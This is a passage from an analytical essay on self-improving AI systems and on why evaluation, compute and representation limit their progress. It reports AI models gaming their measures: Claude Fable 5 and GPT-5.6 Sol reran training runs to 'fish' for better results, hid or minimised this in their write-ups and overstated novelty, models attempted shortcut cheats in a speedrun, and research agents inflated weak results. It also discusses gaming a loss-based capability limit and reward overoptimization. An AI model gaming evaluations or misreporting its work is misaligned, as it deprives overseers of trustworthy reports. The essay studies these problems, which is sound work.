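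Like a Gödel machine, the judge has difficulty predicting from an agent's code how the language model will behave when it runs. But the judge's mistakes only misdirect the search temporarily, and the tests can correct them. With an open model from the Qwen family, SIFT reached 31.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark in 224 CPU-hours, which cost about $34. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours with the same coding model. With o3-mini, four SIFT runs scored between 32% and 35.6% using 30 changes, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 30.7% using 80. However, a newer model wrote SIFT's changes, so the judge may not account for all of the improvement.

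Fu and colleagues also criticise the Huxley-Gödel Machine for testing agents on different random tasks, because an agent that happens to get easy tasks looks better than it is. SIFT uses the same 50 exercises for every agent. This removes one source of noise, but it lets the search adapt to those exercises. In the run with the Qwen model, the best score rose from 16% to 38% on the 50 exercises, but only from 20% to 31.1% on the full benchmark.

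Another approach is to learn more from each test. A failed attempt leaves a log of everything the agent did, and earlier systems showed the model one log when they asked for an improvement. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) often show it two, which requires no new tests. Two logs from the same agent on different tasks can reveal a recurring weakness rather than a one-off mistake. Two agents' logs on the same task may show the weaker agent what the stronger one did differently.

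Liu and colleagues gave their system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 200 tests and 24 changes each. On a sample of Polyglot exercises, both began at 50.8%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% and the new system reached 93.2%. The new system reached only 79.7% without its comparisons between tasks, and 74.6% without its comparisons between agents. Its lead was smaller on SWE-bench, where it scored 78.3% to the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 73.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 60. The agents developed on Polyglot were also tested on a harder benchmark that neither search had used. The new system's agent raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent lowered it to 13.3%.

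Both systems received the same number of evaluation results, so the advantage seems to come from a larger share of proposals succeeding. Better use of the logs led to better proposals. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the expense of testing limited how many times they could repeat the search, so it's unclear how much of the difference would appear in other runs.

The language model probably mattered more than either search method. The starting agent in this experiment scored 50.8% on Polyglot with a 2026 Qwen model, while the one in Wang's experiment scored 20.3% with an older Qwen model of similar size. The two agents may have differed in other ways, but that 30-point gap is about three times the Huxley-Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot with the older model. None of these searches could produce that kind of improvement, because they did not retrain the model.

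### Hyperagents and an editable improvement procedure

To generate improvements, the Darwin Gödel Machine used instructions that people had written specifically for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made these instructions editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including itself. In the main experiments, the researchers still controlled the tests and how the system chose parents.

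On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. This is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement, although the new system had no instructions designed for coding. The researchers also tried two tasks outside software engineering, with separate test problems that the agents never saw during the search:

- In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The median score rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing agent.
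- In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns to move. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a standard reward function.

The starting score of 0% in paper review is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the early progress was just learning the correct format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both tasks. After people rewrote its instructions for these tasks, it scored 59% and 0.348. The hyperagents scored higher than this version, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they had roughly replaced the human work of adapting the system.

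The paper review evaluation only compares each prediction with a conference committee's recorded decision, which takes almost no time. Paper review is supposed to represent tasks that are hard to verify, since reviewers often disagree about a paper's quality, but an agent could match the committees' decisions without being able to write a useful review. The experiment therefore shows that self-modification can work outside coding where a quick score is available, and it provides little evidence about tasks without one.

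The best evidence that the improvement procedure itself got better comes from a third task, grading solutions to olympiad problems. The researchers took hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics, stopped their meta agents from changing, and gave them 50 attempts to produce a good grader. The median score rose from 0 to 0.630, while the original meta agent stayed at 0 with the same number of attempts. The benefit came mostly from the meta agent, the part that makes improvements, since transferring it alone produced a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for the task agent alone.

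Some of the meta agents' additions improved evaluation. One meta agent wrote a tracker that compared the average score of the last five versions with that of the five before, which smooths out some of the noise. Another addition stored conclusions about earlier changes. One entry recorded that a change to paper review had gone too far, so that the agent now accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52% over two versions. EURISKO had kept similar records of which rules had worked, but a language model can also write down a likely reason why a change worked or failed and use it when proposing the next one.

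The head start didn't clearly lead to a better final result. When the meta agents could keep changing over 200 iterations, hyperagents from the earlier runs reached a median of 0.640 on grading and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. If each improvement made the next one easier, the lead should have grown, but the hyperagents that started from scratch nearly caught up.

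Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not show unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The tasks, language models and evaluation stayed fixed, and any of these could have limited progress. They suggest letting hyperagents adapt their own evaluation in future work, and say that keeping it fixed made the experiments more stable and safer. Lenat had protected a core of EURISKO's code for a similar reason.

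## AI systems that improve AI training

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors could rewrite their own code but not the language model they ran on. Improving the model means changing its training, and AI systems now do some of that work with far more computing power than Lenat or Minton had. Some changes to training take a fraction of a second to judge, while others take thousands of hours of computing.

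### Faster code for training Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe this loop:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
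3. A Gemini language model suggests edits to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new version and scores it, often starting with quick tests so that it can drop bad versions early.
5. Promising versions go into the database.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small and heavily used routine, that multiplies large matrices during Gemini training. The kernel divides each multiplication into smaller blocks, and AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for choosing the blocks. Every valid division gives the same product, so the search only had to measure running time. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind (2025). These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

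AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another kernel common in language models, by up to 32.5%. It did this by editing low-level instructions, which could have broken the kernel, so the tests also had to compare the new version's output with the original's.

These results fit the evaluation explanation well. A program can time a kernel thousands of times to average out the noise, and a shorter running time is exactly what the engineers want. The main risk of bias was in the choice of matrix sizes, so Novikov and colleagues collected sizes from real use and kept half of them for the final test. AlphaEvolve took days to do work that had taken experts weeks. A Gemini model had helped train later Gemini models, but a 1% saving does little to improve the edits those later models suggest.

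### What it costs to judge a training method

Researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new learning rule or a different mix of data helps, because such changes produce a different model, whereas a faster kernel leaves the trained model essentially unchanged. OpenRSI, which is building a benchmark for AI research agents, lists sample tasks that take 5,815 to 20,864 hours per run on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training. Its pretraining example takes 18,432 hours, or about two years on one chip, for models with at most about 2.5 billion parameters. By comparison, Fishtest uses 57 days on an ordinary processor core to judge an average change to Stockfish, though one OpenRSI run may cover several experiments.

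Training is also noisy, because the same method gives slightly different results when the random starting values change. If a new method's true benefit equals the standard deviation between runs, the formula for chess matches implies that a researcher who already knew the old method's average would need about eight runs to detect the benefit reliably. At 18,432 hours each, those runs would take about 17 years on one chip. Detecting a benefit a quarter as large would take about 125 runs.

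Researchers can test training methods with much less computing power by using small models, but small runs do not always predict the results of large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A lab could do 100,000 of the small runs with the computing power needed for the large one, and their average would still be 1.1, so the error is bias rather than noise. Some methods do harm at small scale but help at large scale, so a lab that tested only small models would reject them.

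Testing at several sizes can reveal the trend. If the benefit in Davidson's example grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in computing, it would be about 1.8 at 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the computing used in the largest run. Real methods may not follow this pattern. Davidson concluded that this problem weakens the case that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone, but probably only a little. That conclusion rests on a guess that AI companies remeasure their progress every few months, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would test it.

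The compute-scarcity explanation is somewhat persuasive here because, although computers are vastly faster than in the 1980s, the experiments also need more computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which has a great deal of compute.

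### Two models try to match a human method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a new post-training technique, meaning a way to improve a model that has already learned to predict text. For comparison, the researchers used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO was too recent for either model to have seen it, and neither had internet access.

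Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar running times. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Owen's (2026) full report puts Fable 5's method at 2% of SDPO's gain, which the shorter account of the same title treats as no improvement.

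Both models had a score to optimize, but they misused it by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best results. Even if a method does nothing, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Using more computing power this way increases the overestimate, whereas a few fresh runs of the chosen version would have exposed it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were, so people had to check the work carefully.

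Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. SDPO does work, so the experiments led the model to the wrong conclusion, perhaps because its implementation was faulty. An experiment tests only the coded version of an idea, so a researcher who writes worse code also gets less reliable evaluations.

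A simpler test suggests that stronger models can make better use of the same measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had models compete in a speedrun, a contest to train a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. All four had the same goal, so the newer models probably did better because they proposed better changes and tested them more competently. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas were usable in principle, though many were only adjustments to settings. The models also tried several times to cheat with shortcuts that would have been useless in practice.

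### Research questions without a score

Much AI research has no single number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work using "shadow evaluations". The researchers took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, separate credits for GPUs, and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

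Expert grading like this is slow, but ordinary peer review is a poor substitute. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave some submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed research directions much like those of the human authors, then discarded them after tests on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated. In their final papers, they presented these weak negative results as substantial findings.

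The agents failed even though they had plenty of feedback. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. Both also spent less than half of their language model budget. This is good evidence that better proposals matter as well as better evaluation.

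However, an AI review of a finished draft may do little to help a researcher choose what to try next. The researcher also has to judge whether an unfinished project is worth continuing, much as a theorem prover has to estimate whether an unfinished proof is promising. The agents were bad at judging unfinished projects, so they still failed partly because of poor evaluation.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, Codex, and found nearly all the same problems, though stronger models have come out since.

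### Prediction loss as a measure of progress

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can test the result on text that the model has not seen. The usual measure is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/8, its loss would be about 1.16. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 3.2 in this case, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

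In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that AI companies should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

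Measuring the loss of a finished model is quick, and every token is a separate trial. If the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the average over a million independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.002, compared with a gap of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Real tokens are not independent, though, and OpenAI used a fairly small set of its own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the comparison would be biased without a correction.

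In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at 13 OpenAI models for METR and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

This need not mean that AI systems were improving their own training. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problems, and then applied two years of human research all at once. A loss curve can show precisely how much the models improved, but it doesn't show which changes were responsible or whether a person or an AI proposed them.

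Pretraining loss also fails to measure much of what makes models useful. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. The loss also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A system that judged every training change by pretraining loss would not detect improvements from better reinforcement learning, however much text it tested on.

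Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on AI development on loss, because it misses much of a model's capability and is easy to game. A company subject to such a limit would want its model to look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite. A subtler version could give those tokens probability e^−150. If one token in a thousand contained a Z, this would add about 0.15 to the loss, enough to make the model that produced groundbreaking mathematics look like GPT-4.

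Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch obvious tricks but might disagree about what counts as gaming. An AI system trying to lower the loss would have an incentive to cheat, and could do so by training on the test text. Researchers can guard against this by keeping that text where the system can't access it.

### Rising abilities and harder tests

AI systems are quickly getting better at research, including work that is hard to score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks,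 models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

Longer tasks take more skilled work to use as tests. Having three people attempt each of 50 one-hour tasks takes 150 hours, while doing the same with 27-hour tasks would take over 4,000. The models also improved on tasks that are hard to score. This does not fit a strict version of the evaluation explanation, unless skills the models learned on checkable tasks carried over.

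Better proposals are another likely reason. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that language models drastically reduce the number of possible changes a self-improving system has to search through. Older systems often had to search through low-level code or the raw weights of neural networks. But they also point out that modern agents still need reliable ways to evaluate their own work, as EURISKO did.

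Progress on benchmarks may therefore overstate how much of AI research these systems can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) warns that forecasts of automated research rely heavily on whatever is easiest to measure. As an alternative, it lists more than 60 tasks that AI researchers do, from monitoring training runs to deciding what to scale up, and rates how far AI has automated each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are the paper's own estimates, which it describes as quite subjective.

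## How well evaluation, compute and representation explain the cases

The programs in these cases had to judge very different things, at very different costs, and only some of their mistakes averaged out.

| Case | Candidate | Cost per verdict | Noise and bias | Did more compute help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | A position | Under 2 millionths of a second | Biased scores, though deeper search corrects some of the bias | Yes, for six decades |
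| Improving Stockfish | A change to the code | 57 processor-days on average | Much noise, little bias | Yes |
| Solving SAT problems | A partial or complete assignment | A tiny fraction of a second, but far longer for a proof that no assignment exists | Exact checks, rough guesses about where to search | Yes with clause learning, hardly at all without it |
| Rewriting SAT solvers | A whole solver | Up to 556 CPU-hours | Possible bias towards the test problems | Solvers improved, but the experiment did not vary compute alone |
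| Early theorem provers | A finished or unfinished proof | A fraction of a second | Exact for finished proofs, biased for unfinished ones | Only a little |
| AlphaProof | A finished or unfinished proof | A fraction of a second for most steps | Exact for finished proofs, learned estimates for unfinished ones | Yes, together with learning |
| EURISKO | A concept or a rule | 2 to 30 minutes for a simulated battle, about ten times as much for a rule | Both | Nobody tested it |
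| PRODIGY's control rules | A rule | From about 100 practice problems to more than 6,000 | Noise, plus bias in PRODIGY's own filter | More tests found a useful rule in two domains out of three |
| Coding agents that rewrite themselves | A whole agent | About $350 for 60 tasks | Noise, plus bias towards the benchmark | Agents improved, but the experiments did not vary compute alone |
| AI training | A faster kernel or a new training method | From a fraction of a second to thousands of GPU-hours | Noise, plus bias when small runs stand in for large ones | Kernels got faster, but results for new methods are mixed |

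The amount of computation each evaluation takes is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether a program will improve. Judging a change to Stockfish takes over a trillion times as much computation as scoring a position, yet Stockfish has kept improving. Early theorem provers could check a finished proof with almost no computation, but they hardly improved. The type of error in the evaluation is a better predictor. Programs mostly got stronger when extra computing could reduce the errors, by repeating a test or searching deeper.

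The table also lacks the most important evidence for the claim that faster computers did little for programs like EURISKO. EURISKO and AM both stalled on the computers of their day, but nobody ever published a run of EURISKO on a much faster one.

### The case for a shortage of computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976, the same year as AM, that AI's main problem was weak computers. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he estimated that human vision applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-point image every second. Stanford's PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. Moravec compared AI to early aviation. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", but early aircraft designers had weak engines and so had to get everything else right.

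He expected the gap to close within about ten years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) moved the date to the 2020s and explained part of the delay. General computing power had grown 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program in 1990 still ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Funding had fallen or spread across more research groups, which bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was the most visible exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for publicity.

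This makes it hard to compare chess programs fairly with EURISKO. By Moravec's estimate, an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a chess position, so Belle's 160,000 positions per second were equivalent to about 2,600 MIPS. If EURISKO ran at 1 MIPS, Belle did as much work in half an hour as EURISKO did in its 1,300 hours on Traveller. Belle's circuits could only play chess, but chess programs clearly had far more computing power than EURISKO, as well as an easier evaluation problem. Theorem provers were also short of computing power. EQP's computer ran at about 50 MIPS, so its eight-day proof of the Robbins conjecture would have taken more than a year at 1 MIPS.

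In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), John McCarthy, the inventor of LISP, doubted that the ideas of the time would guarantee human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, although he allowed that the shortest route might include Moravec's millionfold increase. He also noted that a slow computer can do a fast computer's work if people are willing to wait. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours, so if a brute-force solution to vision existed, someone should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

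McCarthy's argument also applies to AM. If AM had lacked only speed, it should have kept making discoveries slowly, but its hit rate fell sharply on a computer that was no slower than before. Waiting for a slow program to succeed is impractical, however, when it needs a much faster computer. A search that takes an hour on a computer a million times faster would take 114 years on the slow one.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton draws on a longer record than Moravec had. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, programs built around knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used much more computation. The same thing happened later in computer vision, when neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton argues that hand-built knowledge helps at first but that progress then levels off. By that argument, Lenat's decision to enter common sense by hand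 looks like a mistake.

Researchers could score the results in all the examples in Sutton's essay, by counting wins, comparing a transcript with what the speaker said, or checking the label on a picture. The essay is good evidence that computing power beats hand-built knowledge when a reliable score is available, but it provides much less evidence about programs that have to decide for themselves what is interesting.

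### When a faster computer buys better judgement

The best defense of the compute-scarcity explanation is that when evaluation takes too much computation, the problem is itself a shortage of compute. Moravec made a version of this point in 1976, when he wrote that more processing power would let researchers compare rival methods by experiment. He expected the resulting improvements to speed up the systems that helped find them.

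Suppose judging a rule takes a dozen tests of concepts, which is close to Lenat's estimate. To judge a rule for writing rules, a program might have to write and judge a dozen rules, which takes 144 concept tests. Judging a rule one level higher takes 1,728. If each test is a Traveller battle of a little under eight minutes, judging one rule at each of the three levels takes about an hour and a half, 19 hours and 9 days, respectively. A computer a thousand times faster would finish the third in 13 minutes. But each level multiplies the number of tests by twelve, so a thousandfold speedup makes up for fewer than three extra levels.

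Evaluation can also take more computation as a program gains skills. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes PowerPlay, another of Schmidhuber's designs, which looks for the simplest task it can't yet solve, along with a change to itself that solves the task without losing any earlier skill. If PowerPlay had to repeat every earlier task after each change, a thousand successful changes would require about 500,000 tests, and failed changes would add to that total.

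Moravec also explained how designers avoid impossibly long searches by building in stages. The work grows exponentially with the size of each stage but only in proportion to the number of stages. A device with six parts and ten options for each has a million possible combinations, but a designer who can settle three parts first and then the other three has to try only 2,000. This works only if the designer can tell whether the first three parts are good before adding the rest. A program that can judge unfinished work can therefore do much more with the same computing power, but early theorem provers were bad at judging it.

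### Searching harder with a flawed score

Extra computing helps with noise, but it can make bias worse. Suppose a program tries *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Most candidates have a true quality between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the score measures it accurately. One candidate in 1,000 is worthless but exploits a loophole, as H59 did, and scores above 100. If the program comes across a loophole, it ends up with a worthless candidate. Otherwise, it gets the best of *n* honest ones. On average, the true quality of its choice is

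0.999ⁿ × 100n / (n + 1)

Now suppose there are no loopholes, but one test in 1,000 goes wrong at random and gives the candidate a score above 100. The program can guard against these errors by testing every candidate three times and using the lowest score. The table shows the average true quality of the chosen candidate.

| Candidates tried | Biased test | Noisy test, run once | Noisy test, run three times |
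|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| 30 | 94 | 95 | 97 |
| 100 | 90 | 94 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 68 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

With the biased test, the program does best if it stops after about 31 candidates. If a computer a thousand times faster let it try 10,000 candidates instead of 10, the average quality would fall from 90 to almost nothing. Running the biased test three times would not help, because the loophole works every time. With the noisy test, a faster computer helps as long as some of the extra power is used to repeat tests.

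Bias can be less destructive than this. Suppose every candidate's score has a fixed error about as large as the differences in quality, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, half of the winner's apparent advantage is then real, and its true quality still rises as the program tries more candidates. A collapse requires rare, bad candidates whose scores are far too high. EURISKO was especially vulnerable to such candidates because it could revise the rules it used to judge what was worth pursuing. *Beyond Fixed Representations* describes EURISKO as an early attempt at an evaluator that extends itself.

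*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in language models. One neural network, the "gold" reward model, scored answers in place of human judges. Smaller "proxy" models learned to imitate its scores, and the researchers then used a proxy to pick the best of n answers. The gold score of the chosen answer followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

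Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's usual answers, α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how strongly further selection counteracts that improvement. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Reaching the peak can take many answers because d grows slowly, from about 1.2 for 10 answers to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.6 for a million.

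Larger proxies reached higher peaks. Using a larger language model to write the answers improved them overall but left the gap between proxy and gold scores about the same, so better answers did not correct the flaws in the proxy score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later researchers found the same rise and fall in training methods that have no separate reward model.

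A pass-or-fail test can be biased too. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Suppose a share *p* of attempts are correct and always pass, and a share *f* of the wrong ones pass as well. The first program to pass is then correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

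If p is 20% and f is 10%, the result is 71%. More attempts can't raise it, and a faster computer only produces the same result sooner. When wrong answers were penalized, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below 10.

Even when errors come from noise, repeating an evaluation helps only up to a point. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that looks for possible errors in a solution and then takes repeated votes on whether each one is real. More votes only reduce the noise, so performance levels off once there are enough of them, and the remaining mistakes come from bias.

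### Running EURISKO again

The most direct test of whether EURISKO lacked computing power would be to run the recovered program on a modern computer. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* reports that the code turned up in November 2023, when a search for the AM file names listed in Lenat's thesis led to an archive of Stanford's old computer system. The archive contained AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller, all password-protected until Lenat's death earlier that year. The GitHub user seveno4 then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes".

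The instructions for running Lenat's program explain how to compile, start and stop it, but do not report any discoveries. Nobody seems to have published results from a long run, compared runs with different amounts of computing power, or repeated the work on Traveller. So far, the recovery has shown only that the surviving code is complete enough to run.

*Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) revived two versions of an even older program, the Logic Theorist, which some people regard as the first AI program. People had only ever worked through the 1956 version by hand. Moews ran it and a 1963 version on 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, an early work of formal logic, and found faults in both. The 1956 version could go into an endless loop by replacing a variable with an expression that contained the same variable. The 1963 version used an invalid rule of inference and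 produced a "proof" of a theorem that the program's creators had explained it could not prove.

EURISKO may contain similar surprises, since Lenat's papers left out many technical details. But the Logic Theorist runs did not test extra computing power, because both versions stopped starting new subproblems once they reached limits such as 50 attempts at proof by substitution. A faster computer would have finished the same search sooner. Such a test of EURISKO would have to let it search further than it did in the 1980s and would need some replacement for Lenat's regular reviews of the results.

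### Yudkowsky and Hanson on why EURISKO stalled

In a November 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very rapidly, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He argued that it stalled because it changed itself either blindly or by following simple rules. He thought it lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge about where to look for improvements.

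Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on *k*, the average number of further reactions that each one sets off. If *k* is below 1, one improvement leads to 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, counting itself, and then progress stops. In his example, a program that speeds up other programs makes itself 20% faster and uses the time it saves to find more speedups. Its total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%. If *k* is 1 or more, the process can continue indefinitely.

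Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which was a lack of knowledge. Hanson found that explanation plausible. Yudkowsky replied with little more than a list of his earlier essays. Hanson then argued for Lenat's view in a post on 1 December. As *[SEQ RERUN] I Heart CYC* summarises it, Lenat thought that people overrated the design of AI programs and that someone eventually had to supply the content. Hanson added that if design matters less than content, a better design is less likely to produce a sudden leap.

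Neither of them had an experiment to settle the matter, and a rough model shows why the stall alone can't settle it. Suppose each improvement gives the program time to try c new candidates, a share h of them are useful, and the program recognises and keeps a share a of the useful ones. Then

k = c × h × a

With 60 candidates, a hit rate of 2% and a 50% chance of keeping a useful one, k is 0.6 and each improvement leads to 2.5 in total, including itself. Doubling any of the three numbers raises k to 1.2. A faster computer increases c, a better notation or more knowledge increases h, and better evaluation increases a. EURISKO's stall suggests that the product was too small, but doesn't show which factor was responsible. The model also overestimates improvement, because it leaves out the harm done by bad changes that the program keeps.

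Language models have since provided some support for both Yudkowsky's explanation and Lenat's. They propose much better changes than blind edits do, which fits Yudkowsky's explanation. They can do this partly because they have absorbed a huge amount of written knowledge, which fits Lenat's. But they acquired that knowledge through training with vast computing power, as Sutton would have advised, and not because people entered it by hand.

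### Selection, hit rates and the cleaner comparisons

The selection problem with Wei's benchmarks applies to these cases too, because a method whose results nobody can score leaves no record of rising performance. In chess, easy evaluation may have attracted the computing power. A company that lends a supercomputer gets publicity from a win partly because everyone can see who won. If so, the evaluation and compute-scarcity explanations describe two steps in the same history.

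Selection cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat explained that he also wanted subjects a program could experiment on, yet EURISKO still did relatively poorly in mathematics and programming. Early theorem provers and plain backtracking SAT solvers could also check their answers exactly, but they gained little from faster computers. Easy checking may have helped a method get attention, but it did not ensure that it would improve.

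Differences in hit rate are a more serious problem for the evaluation explanation. Stockfish has better tests than EURISKO had, but most of its proposals also come from people who know the program well, whereas some of EURISKO's came from nearly blind edits. Better proposals can make up for worse tests. In the example of programs that must pass tests, raising the share of correct attempts from 20% to 80% raises the final accuracy from 71% to 98%. Cutting the share of wrong programs that pass from 10% to 1% instead raises it to 96%.

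The two factors are hard to separate even when the tests stay the same. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests when weaker models had written them, so the same tests were less reliable for weaker models.

A few comparisons avoid most of these problems because they change one part of a system and keep nearly everything else the same.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
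|---|---|---|
| The test for keeping control rules | PRODIGY's way of proposing them | PRODIGY's filter could make the planner up to ten times slower, while COMPOSER did at least as well as every other method |
| The size of the proxy reward model | The model that wrote the answers, and the gold score | Larger proxies reached higher true quality |
| The score for choosing where to split the Pythagorean triples problem | The problem and the exact proof check | The estimated search fell from 300,000 CPU-hours to 35,000 |
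| The computer, from 1999 or 2019 | Knuth's solvers and the test problems | The clause-learning solver went from 31 solved problems to 98, and the plain one from 6 to 4 |
| How the Mendel Gödel Machine and its rival used logs of failed attempts | The number of tests and code changes | The best Polyglot score was 93.2% instead of 77.9% |

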